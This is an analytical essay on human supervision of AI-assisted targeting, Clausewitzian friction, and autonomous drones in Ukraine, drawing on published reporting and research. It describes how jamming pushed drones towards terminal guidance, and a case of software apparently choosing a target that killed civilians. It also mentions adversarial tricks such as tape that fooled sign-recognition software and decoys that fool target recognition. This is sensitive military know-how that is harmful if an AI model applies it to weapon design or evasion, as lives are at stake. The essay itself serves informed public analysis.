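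Hill and Gerras quote an officer who said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to Abraham, officers used those seconds mainly to make sure that the target was a man. A second officer complained that there were always another 36,000 targets waiting.

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict who might be one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives.

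Kahn and colleagues also think the reports that decisions were made in seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation to suggest that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Analysts could have followed a rule to check every target and still spent little time on each, and the officer who took 20 seconds may not have been typical. The officers were anonymous, and the military had its reputation to protect. Records of when each analyst opened and approved a file would help to settle the matter, but none are public. If Kahn and colleagues are right, that is hardly reassuring. An officer who approves a name because his commanders have decided to tolerate one error in ten is not showing automation bias, and training him to be more sceptical would not change the policy.

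Reviewing 1,000 targets at 20 seconds each takes 5.6 hours, so one person can do it in a shift. At ten minutes each, it takes 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. If one in ten names is wrong, the list contains 100 mistakes. If ten minutes of checking would catch half of them, analysts would spend about three hours and 20 minutes for each person they removed from the list. Checking all 37,000 names at this pace would take about 26 analysts a month, each working an eight-hour shift every day.

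Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven system performed as well with 20 people as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had during the invasion of Iraq. An army at war that saves that many people by automating its targeting could assign some of them to check the results. The extra minutes spent checking are wasted, however, if the analysts see only the data that the software has already used.

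### What a good supervisor adds

The imaginary checkpoint, with 980 civilians and 20 attackers, shows how much difference supervision can make. Suppose the machine has a sensitivity of 2 and proposes to fire at anyone who scores above 1. A guard then examines each person it proposes. He has the same sensitivity and threshold as the machine, and makes his mistakes independently.

| Who decides | Civilians shot (of 980) | Attackers missed (of 20) |
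|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 155 | 3 |
| Machine, with a guard who checks every alert | 25 | 6 |
| Machine, with a guard who accepts 60% of alerts unchecked | 103 | 4 |
| Machine alone, with its threshold raised until it misses 6 attackers | 72 | 6 |

The guard who checks every alert saves 130 civilians but lets three more attackers through. Setting the machine to require more evidence would also have spared some of those civilians, but at the same number of missed attackers it would still shoot 72 civilians, compared with 25 when the guard checks. So the guard makes the pair more cautious and also better at telling civilians from attackers. Most of this benefit disappears when he accepts 60 per cent of the alerts unchecked, and all of it would disappear if he always made the same mistakes as the machine.

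The guard also examines only about 172 people, instead of the 1,000 he would have to examine alone. At ten minutes each, that takes him 29 hours over several months. Iron Dome reduces its operators' workload in a similar way, by predicting where each rocket will land and ignoring those headed for open ground. But a supervisor who sees only the alerts can't catch what the machine overlooks. None of the experiments on advice tested this kind of error, though some of the staff who prepared the Minab target list reportedly relied on Maven to warn them about old information.

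Training should help most if it includes the machine's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A very reliable weapon may therefore have the least attentive supervisors. Airports insert images of fictional weapons into baggage X-rays to keep screeners alert. Similarly, an army could insert false tracks into an air defence display during exercises.

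Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive the machine's advice, or giving that advice only when they ask for it. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but they may be less effective when the evidence is poor. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time and committed to an answer before they received the robot's advice, and most of them still deferred to it.

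Air defence offers some indirect evidence in favour of supervision. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries may have had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft in 2003, and they shot down two. Crews, procedures and software together were nearly always right. The crews' contribution is hard to measure because a launch that an operator prevents leaves no wreckage and rarely leads to an inquiry. Confirmed vetoes are therefore much harder to find in public records than failures.

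A supervisor's hesitation is useful if the delay brings new evidence. The Tornado was about to change its flight path, and a few more seconds would probably have corrected the label on the screen. The Patriot crew could also have used the time to ask another unit, if they'd had a proper link to one. Looking at the same score on a list for another twenty seconds would achieve very little.

Even a supervisor with enough time and good evidence has to be ready to interrupt. In December 2024, a US Navy cruiser shot down one of the navy's own F/A-18s over the Red Sea. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the investigation found that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. People decided to fire, so this was not a failure to supervise an autonomous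 weapon. But a person on the loop would have to do what the captain did not and stop an attack that colleagues believe is justified, based on a doubtful report.

The way people assign blame may discourage an operator on the loop from stopping an attack. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people condemn harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Because the weapon fires unless the operator intervenes, he can expect less blame for allowing a wrong attack than for stopping a right one. Designers could reverse this incentive by making the weapon hold fire unless someone confirms the attack, at least where a delay would put nobody's life at risk.

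## Can friction be engineered out of war?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked a proper link to other units. The analyst who noticed changes at the Minab school recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. Engineers know how to fix faults like these. Since the 1990s, American officers and planners have argued that connecting sensors, computers and weapons well enough can spare commanders much of the friction that Clausewitz described. In the best-known reply, *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, the retired Air Force officer and defence analyst Barry Watts (2004) argues that friction is part of fighting itself, so technology can shift it from one side to the other but cannot abolish it.

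### The system of systems

Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the mid-1990s, made an influential case for the optimists in *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems* (1996) and in his introduction to Libicki and Johnson's *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* (1995). He sorted new military technology into three groups: sensors that watch a wide area in all weathers, computers and communications that turn the sensors' data into an understanding of the battle, and precise weapons. The Pentagon tended to buy these one by one, and he thought it overlooked what they could do together. With a "system of systems", he argued, American commanders would know far more than their opponents about everything of military significance, including the enemy's plan. They could also assign the right mission to the right unit and learn sooner what each attack had achieved.

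In the same book, Michael Sovereign works out what this might mean if Iraqi armour drove towards Kuwait. In his scenario, US commanders know where the enemy's units are, though not where each vehicle is, and they attack with munitions that choose their own aim points. Sovereign calculates that a modest force could knock out more than 2,500 of about 4,600 targets on the first day. His figures assume that the enemy takes no countermeasures, although he acknowledges that a real enemy would attack the sensors, spread out its forces and try to delay the data.

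Other planners developed the idea under the name "network-centric warfare". *Network Centric Warfare* (Alberts, Garstka and Stein, 1999) defines it as a way to increase combat power by networking sensors, decision makers and "shooters". AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, summarises the reasoning in a 2001 Defense Department report. A well-connected force shares more information, which improves the information and gives everyone a similar picture of the battle. Units can then coordinate without waiting for orders, and commanders can decide faster, so the force fights better. Without a network, a scout who spots a tank column radios his headquarters, which plots the position and passes it to the artillery. With a network, the column can appear on the gunners' screens as soon as the scout marks it.

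These planners promised less than their critics often suggest. Owens denied that his system offered omniscience, and wrote that what counts is how much fog and friction affect one side relative to the other. Alberts and colleagues accepted that friction would always be part of war, but argued that a better picture of whatever moves or emits signals still reduces uncertainty. Watts quotes bolder claims from others, including a forecast that American commanders would "see and understand everything on a battlefield" and a policy group's expectation of "near-perfect clarity and accuracy" for one side and none for the other. Owens encouraged such hopes by titling his book *Lifting the Fog of War*.

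The best evidence for the optimists comes from Watts himself. In the 1991 Gulf War, American F-15 fighters, usually helped by a radar plane, shot down 28 Iraqi fighters without losing one of their own. In later mock battles, F-15s with a new data link faced the same combination of F-15s and radar plane. The link showed each pilot which aircraft were friendly or hostile and which targets the others in his flight had chosen. Pilots with the link won by four to one or better. Both sides' aircraft were much the same, so most of the advantage must have come from information.

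Claims for AI-enabled command rest on the same reasoning. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (James Johnson, 2022) describes a Pentagon plan to use machine learning to gather and interpret data from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, so that US forces complete Boyd's cycle faster than an adversary. Writers in the Chinese army's newspaper expect AI to automate the cycle. Such claims are worth taking seriously because the US Army's twenty-person targeting cell used Maven to match a far larger one.

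### Watts's three sources of friction

In a study first published in 1996, Watts reduces Clausewitz's long list of sources of friction to three: human limits, dispersed information and the nonlinearity of combat.

Watts's main evidence on human limits comes from mock air combat. When four fighters meet four others, the pilots on each side must tell friend from enemy and divide the targets between them in seconds, while manoeuvres press them into their seats with a force of up to nine times their weight. Billy Sparks, a combat pilot who had helped run or analyse three large trials, thought he had never seen a group do this perfectly and that pilots were about a third as efficient at it as they believed. Watts reports that small differences in the pilots' awareness of the situation affected the results more than differences in aircraft, weapons or numbers.

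Dispersed information means that the facts a commander needs are scattered among many people and places, and he cannot get some of them before he has to decide. Watts compares this to a centrally planned economy, where no planner can collect everything that individual buyers and sellers know. He asks anyone who has held a senior post to recall how much they did not know about their own organisation. Information is also scattered in time. If an enemy commander has not yet decided where to attack tomorrow, no sensor can detect his decision today.

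A process is nonlinear when its results are out of proportion to their causes, so that a tiny difference at the start can lead to a completely different ending. Watts illustrates this with a simple equation called the logistic map:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *k* *x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ)

The variable *x* is a number between 0 and 1, and each value determines the next. For most values of *k* below about 3.57, the sequence settles down or repeats. Above that it can become chaotic, meaning that nobody can predict it for long even though its rules are exact. If *k* is 4, an error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, on average. If you know the starting value to one part in a thousand, your forecast is useless after about ten steps. Knowing it to one part in a million extends the forecast by only about ten more.

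War does not follow this equation, but something similar happens in a very simple model of a battle that Watts takes from James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa of the RAND Corporation. Blue has *B* troops and Red has *R*. At each step Blue loses *R*/2048 and Red loses *B*/512, so each Blue soldier inflicts four times the losses that a Red soldier does. Each side calls for 300 reinforcements when its losses or the ratio of forces reach a set level, and they arrive 70 steps later. Each side withdraws at another set level. Starting with more troops does not always help Red. When Blue starts with 500, Red can win with as few as 884 and lose with as many as 1,623, and the winner changes several times between those two numbers.

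The decision to call for reinforcements causes the reversals. When Dewar and his colleagues scheduled reinforcements in advance, regardless of how the battle was going, the reversals generally disappeared. They warned against assuming that real battles work like their model. Watts is less cautious, and finds the result suggestive because chaotic behaviour occurs in so many physical systems.

He concludes that technology may reduce friction in one area, but that friction will "balloon" in others. Digital networks, for example, give an enemy new ways to deceive their users, and clearer information may pressure people to make life-or-death decisions faster.

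### If machines fought machines

If two fleets of autonomous weapons fought over an empty sea, the human limits that Watts describes would matter much less. Aircraft that share their data can divide four targets between them almost instantly, and no machine blacks out in a tight turn. This weakens his case considerably, because he writes that the presence of people alone seems enough to make friction impossible to eliminate. His air combat data also can't show what happens when nobody is in the cockpit.

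People would still choose the war's aims, design the machines and keep them supplied, and they could do all of this badly. No weapon could remove friction in the sense Watts uses in the preface to his 2004 edition, where he counts the trouble the United States had in stabilizing Iraq after its victory as friction.

Information would remain dispersed. Each fleet would have to find an enemy that was hiding, jamming radio links and sending out decoys, and even a perfect computer can only use the data it receives.

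Nonlinearity would also remain. Here the RAND model is more relevant to machines than to people, because its two sides automatically apply a rule to a ratio, with no fear, fatigue or confusion. The outcome is still erratic. A fleet could become more predictable by following a fixed schedule whatever happened, but an enemy who worked out the schedule could exploit it.

So machines would remove a good deal of friction but leave two of its three sources in place, which means that nobody can abolish it. It does not follow that friction always reappears somewhere else in equal measure. Watts says that if both sides had the new data link, both would be better off than before, although neither would keep its advantage. Total friction can therefore fall, at least for a time. His judgement that friction was about as great in 1991 as in the German attack on France in 1940 rests on rough measures, such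 as how quickly each side made decisions and how many attractive options it had.

His concept is also so broad that it is hard to imagine a war that would count against it. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (2024), from the *Naval War College Review*, is more moderate and seems closer to the evidence. It argues that new technologies appear to reduce some kinds of friction and amplify others, and may introduce new ones.

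### The Millennium Challenge exercise

In the summer of 2002 the US military tested some of the optimists' ideas in Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined computer simulation with live forces. It cost about $250 million and involved about 13,500 people. The American side, Blue, used a shared database that described the enemy as a set of connected systems, so that commanders could find the links whose loss would hurt the enemy most. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general and long-standing critic of such ideas, commanded Red, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf.

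Micah Zenko reconstructs the exercise in *Red Team* (2015). When Blue sent an ultimatum, Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. He expected Blue to listen to his radios and telephones, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier and launched aircraft with light signals. His forces then fired a large salvo of missiles and sent in small boats, overwhelming the fleet's defences within minutes. Blue lost 16 or 19 ships, depending on the account, including an aircraft carrier.

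The controllers refloated the ships and continued the exercise. They also made Red switch on air defence radars where Blue could destroy them, and barred it from shooting at some of the aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper gave up his command in protest. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the restart, saying it gave the participants nearly two more weeks of experiments instead of leaving them idle. That justifies refloating the ships but not the restrictions on Red, because an exercise in which the enemy isn't allowed to fight back freely can't show that a plan would work against one who can.

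The number of ships lost is weak evidence about a real war, because software decided how many missiles got through. Red's use of couriers is more informative, because Blue's picture of the enemy depended partly on signals that Red could choose not to send. Alberts and colleagues had limited their claim to what observers can learn from things that move or emit. Van Riper cut his emissions and moved before Blue expected him to.

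### A bridge over the Euphrates

David Talbot's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004) describes one of the larger battles of the 2003 invasion. On 2 April a battalion under Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone seized a bridge over the Euphrates, south-west of Baghdad. Marcone had about 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 Bradley fighting vehicles. He received one useful warning, an intercept indicating that a single Iraqi brigade was coming from the airport. But at three in the morning, three brigades attacked from different directions, with 25 to 30 tanks, at least 70 other armoured vehicles and between 5,000 and 10,000 men. Marcone told Talbot that, in effect, he had been gathering intelligence for his headquarters rather than receiving it.

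Higher headquarters generally had a better picture than he did. Fast-moving units outran the relays that carried their data, and some had to stop to download it. In 1999, Alberts and colleagues had listed a lack of connectivity and bandwidth for "that stubborn last mile" among the network's likely shortfalls. Better radios would help, so this problem supports Owens's view as much as Watts's.

Other gaps had less to do with equipment. A week into the war, General William Wallace, who commanded the US Army corps in Iraq, said that the enemy was a bit different from the one his staff had war-gamed against. The Americans knew that Iraq had paramilitary fighters, but not how they would fight, and they could not have learned this from drone photographs, even of every fighter.

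The network did much better at showing the Americans where their own units were. Many vehicles carried Blue Force Tracker, which displayed friendly forces on a map. Watts notes that the main benefit of early Israeli drones also turned out to be keeping track of Israeli troops. Friendly forces are easier to track than the enemy because they cooperate.

Marcone's battalion beat off the attack. He had not known how many brigades were coming, but the Iraqis were much more confused. The *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), for which Kevin Woods and colleagues interviewed captured Iraqi leaders, describes how the regime misread the invasion. On the day Marcone took the bridge, General Raad al-Hamdani, whose corps was defending the area, learned at a meeting in Baghdad that Saddam Hussein considered the advance from the south a deception and expected the main attack to come from Jordan.

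The invasion therefore fits Owens's more modest claim, that the side with less friction wins, but not the forecast that commanders would see everything. It is not a clean test even of the modest claim, because the Americans also had better tanks, better training and control of the air, and Watts points out that the Iraqis were not first-rate opponents. In April 2003, while the fighting was still going on, McMaster's *Crack in the Foundation* criticised the assumption that technology would give commanders dominant knowledge. McMaster was an army officer who had led a cavalry troop in the 1991 war.

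### Cheaper prediction, dearer judgement

Wallace's remark points to a difference between knowing where an enemy is and knowing what to do about him. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay build on a related distinction. They define prediction as using available information to fill in missing information, which includes recognising a tank in a blurred photograph as well as forecasting its next move. They define judgement as deciding which outcomes to seek and how bad each kind of mistake would be. They argue that AI makes prediction easier, which makes judgement and good data more valuable, just as cheaper cars make roads more valuable.

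An army can therefore safely automate a decision only when it has plenty of reliable data and people agree on what they want. Ordering spare parts often meets both conditions, but deciding whether to start an offensive usually meets neither. Automation is especially dangerous when the aim is clear but the data are poor, because the system looks ready to use and will efficiently do the wrong thing. The strike on the Minab school fits this description, because the planners wanted to hit military sites and the record listed the school as one.

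At the imaginary checkpoint with 980 civilians and 20 attackers, however, better prediction makes differences in judgement matter much less. Sensitivity there is a matter of prediction, while the relative harm of the two mistakes is a matter of judgement. One guard thinks missing an attacker is 133 times as bad as shooting a civilian, and another thinks it is 2.4 times as bad. At a sensitivity of 2, the first shoots 302 civilians and the second shoots 6. At a sensitivity of 4, the first shoots 39 and the second shoots 3. The gap shrinks because there are fewer doubtful cases to disagree about.

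Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim is more convincing for a whole army than for one checkpoint. If identifying targets becomes much easier, commanders will consider far more of them. Someone then has to judge each target or write a rule that covers them all, and a badly judged rule can do more harm than one guard's poor judgement.

Johnson also expects human judgement to become more important, but he bases his argument on Boyd's work. He stresses orientation, rather than the speed that people who quote Boyd usually stress, because people's experience, culture and purpose shape what they notice and what they consider doing. If the orientation is wrong, a machine that shortens the other stages of Boyd's decision cycle will produce a wrong answer sooner. Boyd also wrote that the faster rhythm of small units has to fit within the slower rhythm of the levels above them, or the whole force loses cohesion.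 If AI speeds up a company's decisions but not its headquarters', the company may win a fight that no longer serves the plan.

Johnson is also sceptical of attempts to confine AI to small tactical decisions, because such decisions can have strategic effects. Software that sorts a commander's information influences his decision before he makes it, by leaving things out. Johnson shares Hill and Gerras's worry that officers under pressure will reconfigure their systems without permission, and adds that this could bring them into conflict with the rest of the force.

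Johnson's argument from nonlinearity is weaker, because chaos prevents people as well as machines from predicting the outcomes of war. He writes that machines cannot predict them, while human experience and intuition give people "a sporting chance". But the people who planned for a short war in 1914 had experience and intuition, and they were wrong about its length. If people have an advantage, it must be in coping with surprises rather than foreseeing them, which researchers could test.

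### What has changed since 2025?

In 2022, Johnson described AI as good at narrow tasks with fixed rules, unlike people, who can reason from incomplete evidence to the best explanation. That description is out of date, because general-purpose systems now write software, work through unfamiliar documents and suggest explanations for things they weren't specifically trained on. They still make mistakes that a careful person would not, but a commander can no longer assume that only human staff can handle a new problem.

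This progress most weakens the part of Watts's argument that depends on human limits. He wrote that a person can absorb and act on only so much in a given time. Software can now read the reports that a tired staff would skip, and the twenty-person targeting cell suggests how much work it can take over. Software still has limits, but they differ from human ones and may produce new kinds of friction.

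Much of what we call missing information has been recorded but nobody has looked it up, and better AI could help find it. A capable system with access to both databases at Minab might well have found the analyst's note from 2019. But someone would have had to connect the databases, and the commanders who reportedly set aside the existing alerts could have set aside another. AI also makes the enemy's intentions no easier to look up, and it can help an enemy produce convincing decoys.

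Better technology does the least to reduce the friction that comes from nonlinearity. If errors in a forecast grow as they do in the logistic map, even enormous improvements in data and computing extend its useful range only a little. Two sides with fast AI would also react to each other more often per hour, so they might reach the limit of any forecast in less time.

A different challenge to Goldfarb and Lindsay is that a system trained on a commander's orders and past choices might predict what he would decide, which turns some of his judgement into a prediction problem. This should work best for routine choices with many precedents. It helps less when he has never faced such a choice or has not made up his mind. The system will also copy any bad judgement in his past choices.

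A rerun of Millennium Challenge would be a good way to measure how much has changed. Both sides would have current AI, and the controllers would let Red win if it could.

### Less friction than the enemy

According to RealClearWorld's *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (2023), John Boyd complained in his notes that Clausewitz wanted only to overcome friction on his own side, and asked "why not magnify friction for the adversary commanders?" Van Riper magnified friction for Blue by giving it fewer signals to intercept and less time to react. This made Blue's technology less useful, so he didn't need better technology than Blue had.

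An army can therefore reasonably aim for less friction than its enemy, and the F-15 pilots with the data link show how large the benefit can be. But the advantage may not last. Even Owens expected the edge from past military revolutions to erode, and in his 1995 introduction he promised a radically better edge only until an opponent had such a system too. Watts expects that when opposing pilots are equally equipped, the outcome will again depend on who uses the display better.

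Having less friction than the enemy also does little to protect bystanders. It wins battles, but whether a crew shoots the wrong aircraft depends on how much confusion remains on its own side. In March 2003 the Americans understood the war far better than the Iraqis did, but one of their Patriot batteries still shot down a British Tornado returning to base.

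## What new confusion do autonomous weapons bring?

A Patriot battery with no crew could have shot down the same Tornado, because its computer had mislabelled the aircraft. Autonomous weapons can also fail in ways that a crew would not. Hughes thinks AI will thicken the fog of war for four reasons. Armed forces respond to better equipment by asking more of each person, so a bomber that once needed nearly a dozen people now flies with two. Software infers an enemy's intentions from statistical patterns, but war keeps producing situations that no data set covers. Faster weapons leave people less time to check. An enemy can also use AI to deceive people, or deceive the AI itself.

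Nikolas Gardner's *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* takes the more moderate view that technology both removes and adds friction. The war in Ukraine is the best test of both arguments, because Russia and Ukraine have given drones more autonomy largely to overcome one kind of friction, the jamming of radio links.

### How jamming pushed both sides towards autonomy

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is a small FPV (first-person view) aircraft, which the pilot steers into the target by watching video from its camera. The video and his commands travel by radio, and a jammer blocks them by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 study from a Washington think tank, describes portable Russian jammers that protect the 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target.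 The pilot therefore loses control as the drone nears the target, when he most needs it. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces complained that Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones.

Ukrainian jamming had a similar effect on Russia. The Russian V2U drone navigates by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia chose this method because Ukraine had disrupted satellite navigation so effectively.

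The usual answer to a jammed link is terminal guidance, in which software flies the last part of the attack. CSIS describes how this works with VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system:

1. Before the mission, the pilot enters a code that enables the targeting function. An enemy who captures the drone cannot use the function without it.
2. He flies towards the target area. If he meets jamming on the way, he can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone comes out on the other side.
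3. He searches for a target, checks it in an enlarged part of the picture and locks on.
4. The software tracks the target and steers the drone into it. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections.

A module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, uses two algorithms for the last step, one to follow the target and one to fly the drone. A neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as the target moves. The module costs about $50 to $100.

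CSIS reports that drones can now lock on to a target from an average of one kilometre away, well outside the range of a portable jammer. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 36 seconds. The pilot is in the loop because he chose what to attack. But if jamming cuts the link during those 36 seconds, then, like a gunner who has fired a shell, he cannot call off the attack.

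As an alternative to autonomy, both armies also countered jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands that jammers cannot disrupt. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) suggests that Russia did this partly to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. The cable keeps a person in control until impact, but its length limits the drone's range.

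### How often do these drones hit?

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from a trial, and the manufacturers had a commercial interest in reporting success. CSIS also reports that a unit now needs one or two drones for each target instead of eight or nine. This largely restates the first claim, because a unit will need eight drones on average if one in eight succeeds.

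The size of the improvement also depends on how experienced the pilot was. In 2024 a Ukrainian official put the hit rate of most FPV units at 30 to 50 per cent, and that of new pilots as low as 10 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. A rate of 75 per cent would roughly double an experienced pilot's hit rate. The same official predicted that AI would bring hit rates of around 80 per cent, so a forecast close to the later result was already public.

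Some users were much less impressed in 2025. The Institute for the Study of War quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and still called the technology "raw". He said that quadcopters had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres, half the average distance CSIS gives. A pilot quoted by Euromaidan Press said the software had trouble with a vehicle on uneven ground. These accounts may describe different cameras and software, which is one reason to distrust a single figure for all of them.

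Use has grown enormously since then. Janes (2026), a defence publisher, reports that Ukraine sent more than 10,000 Hornet drones against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance. This growth is some evidence that the guidance works, because an army is unlikely to keep using a weapon on this scale if it gets nothing from it. The figures come from one defence source and count launches rather than hits, so they do not give a hit rate.

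A hit rate would also not show whether drones hit the right targets. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot says he could not have hit a target 20 kilometres away without the extra guidance. Reuters says the target appeared to be a Russian tank. Terminal guidance makes the drone more likely to reach whatever the pilot locked on to, but it does not correct him if he has mistaken a tractor for a tank.

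A good trial would have the same pilots fly attack drones with the guidance switched on or off at random, in the same sector and under the same jamming. A second drone would record what each attack drone hit. No such trial appears to be public.

### When the software chooses the target

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe that software chose the final target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The drone had no antenna for communicating with an operator, and none of the drones in its group of about six transmitted radio signals. Its minicomputer was not encrypted, and the experts say the code showed what kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. They think an operator programmed it to fly to the gas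 station, where the software was to pick out something like a propane tank.

Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that the missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone can follow a programmed route without choosing anything. The code is much better evidence, but it reached the public through Ukrainian officials, and The New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, says that if the findings hold up, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

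The software may have contributed less to the deaths than this suggests. People chose to attack a civilian gas station, and a piloted drone could have killed the same three people. The software apparently chose which part of the site to hit, but the drone missed and flew into the wall of a nearby building. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone had programmed the software to check for people and hold off if it found any.

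A Ukrainian drone maker has described a test that went further. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), which relays a New Scientist report, describes quadcopters that flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and then attacked whatever targets their software found. The drones sent back no video, so soldiers had to send piloted drones afterwards to see what had happened. The maker says they found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck. He supplied the technology but did not attend the test, and no recording shows the attacks. He was also speaking about two years after the event. If his account is true, humans were fully out of the loop, and the army had to infer what its own weapons had done.

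Weapons that select targets without human approval still seem to be rare. Industry sources told New Scientist that Ukraine bars AI from the final stage of an engagement. That presumably means the decision to attack, since terminal guidance is widespread. But former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing drones over Crimea that select their own targets, according to Meduza, so either the rule allows tests or it is looser than the sources described. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in an August 2026 Business Insider interview, relayed by the Ukrainian news agency Unian, that the systems now on the battlefield still largely keep a person in the loop. The Institute for the Study of War was already describing a Russian drone in 2025 that reportedly selected targets without an operator's approval. Russia was said to be launching 30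 to 50 of them a day.

### Strange scenes and deliberate tricks

Developers train recognition software by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. The software may then do well on similar pictures but badly on a scene that differs in ways a person would hardly notice. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that most of AI's impressive successes have come in commerce, and that the conditions that make it viable there may not hold in war. CSIS lists fog, snow, darkness and dense city streets among the conditions that still hamper target recognition in Ukraine.

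Footage published in January 2024 shows one such failure. A Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The video does not show why. The vehicle may no longer have resembled the stored image as the drone came close, or something else may have broken the lock. Either way, the mistake is odd by human standards, because a pilot might easily miss the vehicle but would be unlikely to mistake debris for it at the last second.

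The crash into the wall in Zaporizhzhia may have a similar cause. A Ukrainian expert who assessed the system said its makers had trained it in virtual reality. A simulated gas station might not have a building in the way. But pilots also fly into walls, and one crash cannot show that the training was at fault.

An enemy can deliberately create unfamiliar scenes. Hughes describes researchers who used a few strips of tape to make a driverless car's software mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph sign, and others who used dabs of paint to make an algorithm classify a small turtle as a rifle. Neither trick would fool a person, but inflatable tanks and false guns, which both sides use in Ukraine, can fool people and software alike. CSIS lists such decoys among the main problems for recognition software, but also reports that AI can spot some that fool people. Both can be true if the software does well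 against decoys it was trained on and badly against new ones.

Civilians have tried deception too. 24ur's *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* reports that people in Zaporizhzhia now hang plastic sheets at an angle over gas tanks to disguise their shape. Nobody has published evidence that this works. If it does, it will work best against a drone with no remote pilot, because a pilot watching the video could guess what was under the sheet.

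Hughes worries most about the opposite trick, in which an enemy makes something harmless look like a valid target. An army could do this to draw fire onto civilians and then blame the other side. No confirmed case from Ukraine seems to be public.

### What the operator no longer knows

Terminal guidance lets an attack continue after the link fails, but the operator then cannot see how it ends. Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul* recounts an attack on a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses near the village of Borysivka. Jamming had stopped two ordinary drones. The pilot, known as Lipa, then flew an AI-guided quadcopter called a Bumblebee, selected the target and pressed a button. He lost contact during the approach, but another drone filmed the Bumblebee hitting the building and exploding. It is unknown whether anyone inside was hurt.

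In this case the lost link did no apparent harm, because the building did not move. The risk grows with the length of the unsupervised flight. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* gives the example of a drone flying 200 kilometres alone. If its system develops an error, it could threaten friendly troops or civilians, and the operator might not find out until too late.

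Operators can also misunderstand a weapon that works exactly as designed. In the clearest documented case, from 2003, a Patriot fired unexpectedly when its crew brought the launchers to ready, according to Scharre. Nobody seems to have published a comparable inquiry from Ukraine, but the conditions for such mistakes exist there. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. That may be enough time to learn how to start a target lock, but it leaves little time to learn when the lock is likely to fail. Ukrainian forces also often use "autonomous" for any unmanned system, so a soldier who hears that his drone is autonomous still knows very little about what it will do.

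The short training also counts partly against Hughes's expectation that technology will demand more of each person. A pilot with terminal guidance needs less skill than one without it. But Ukraine also hopes that autonomy will let one person control many drones at once. If that happens, operators will have less attention for each drone, as Hughes predicted.

### When every copy has the same fault

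In Ukraine, a design fault affected every X2, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Skydio. Skydio had designed it to meet US military requirements from the early 2010s, when planners had Iraq and Afghanistan in mind and expected little jamming, so it used fixed radio frequencies. Russian jammers cut its communications and reduced its range, and it got a bad reputation among Ukrainian troops. The fault was in the radio rather than in any AI, but software faults spread the same way, because every drone that runs the same program has the same flaws.

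Identical weapons can be more dangerous than soldiers even if they make no more mistakes on average. Suppose an army sends out 100 attackers a day, and each has a 5 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target. Soldiers and machines would both average five mistakes a day. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of 20 or more in one day is about one in ten million. But if the attackers are identical machines that all meet the same situation, they all make the same choice, so on average all 100 attack the wrong target one day in 20 and none do on the other days.

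Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. The standard deviation of the daily number of mistakes is

√( *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] )

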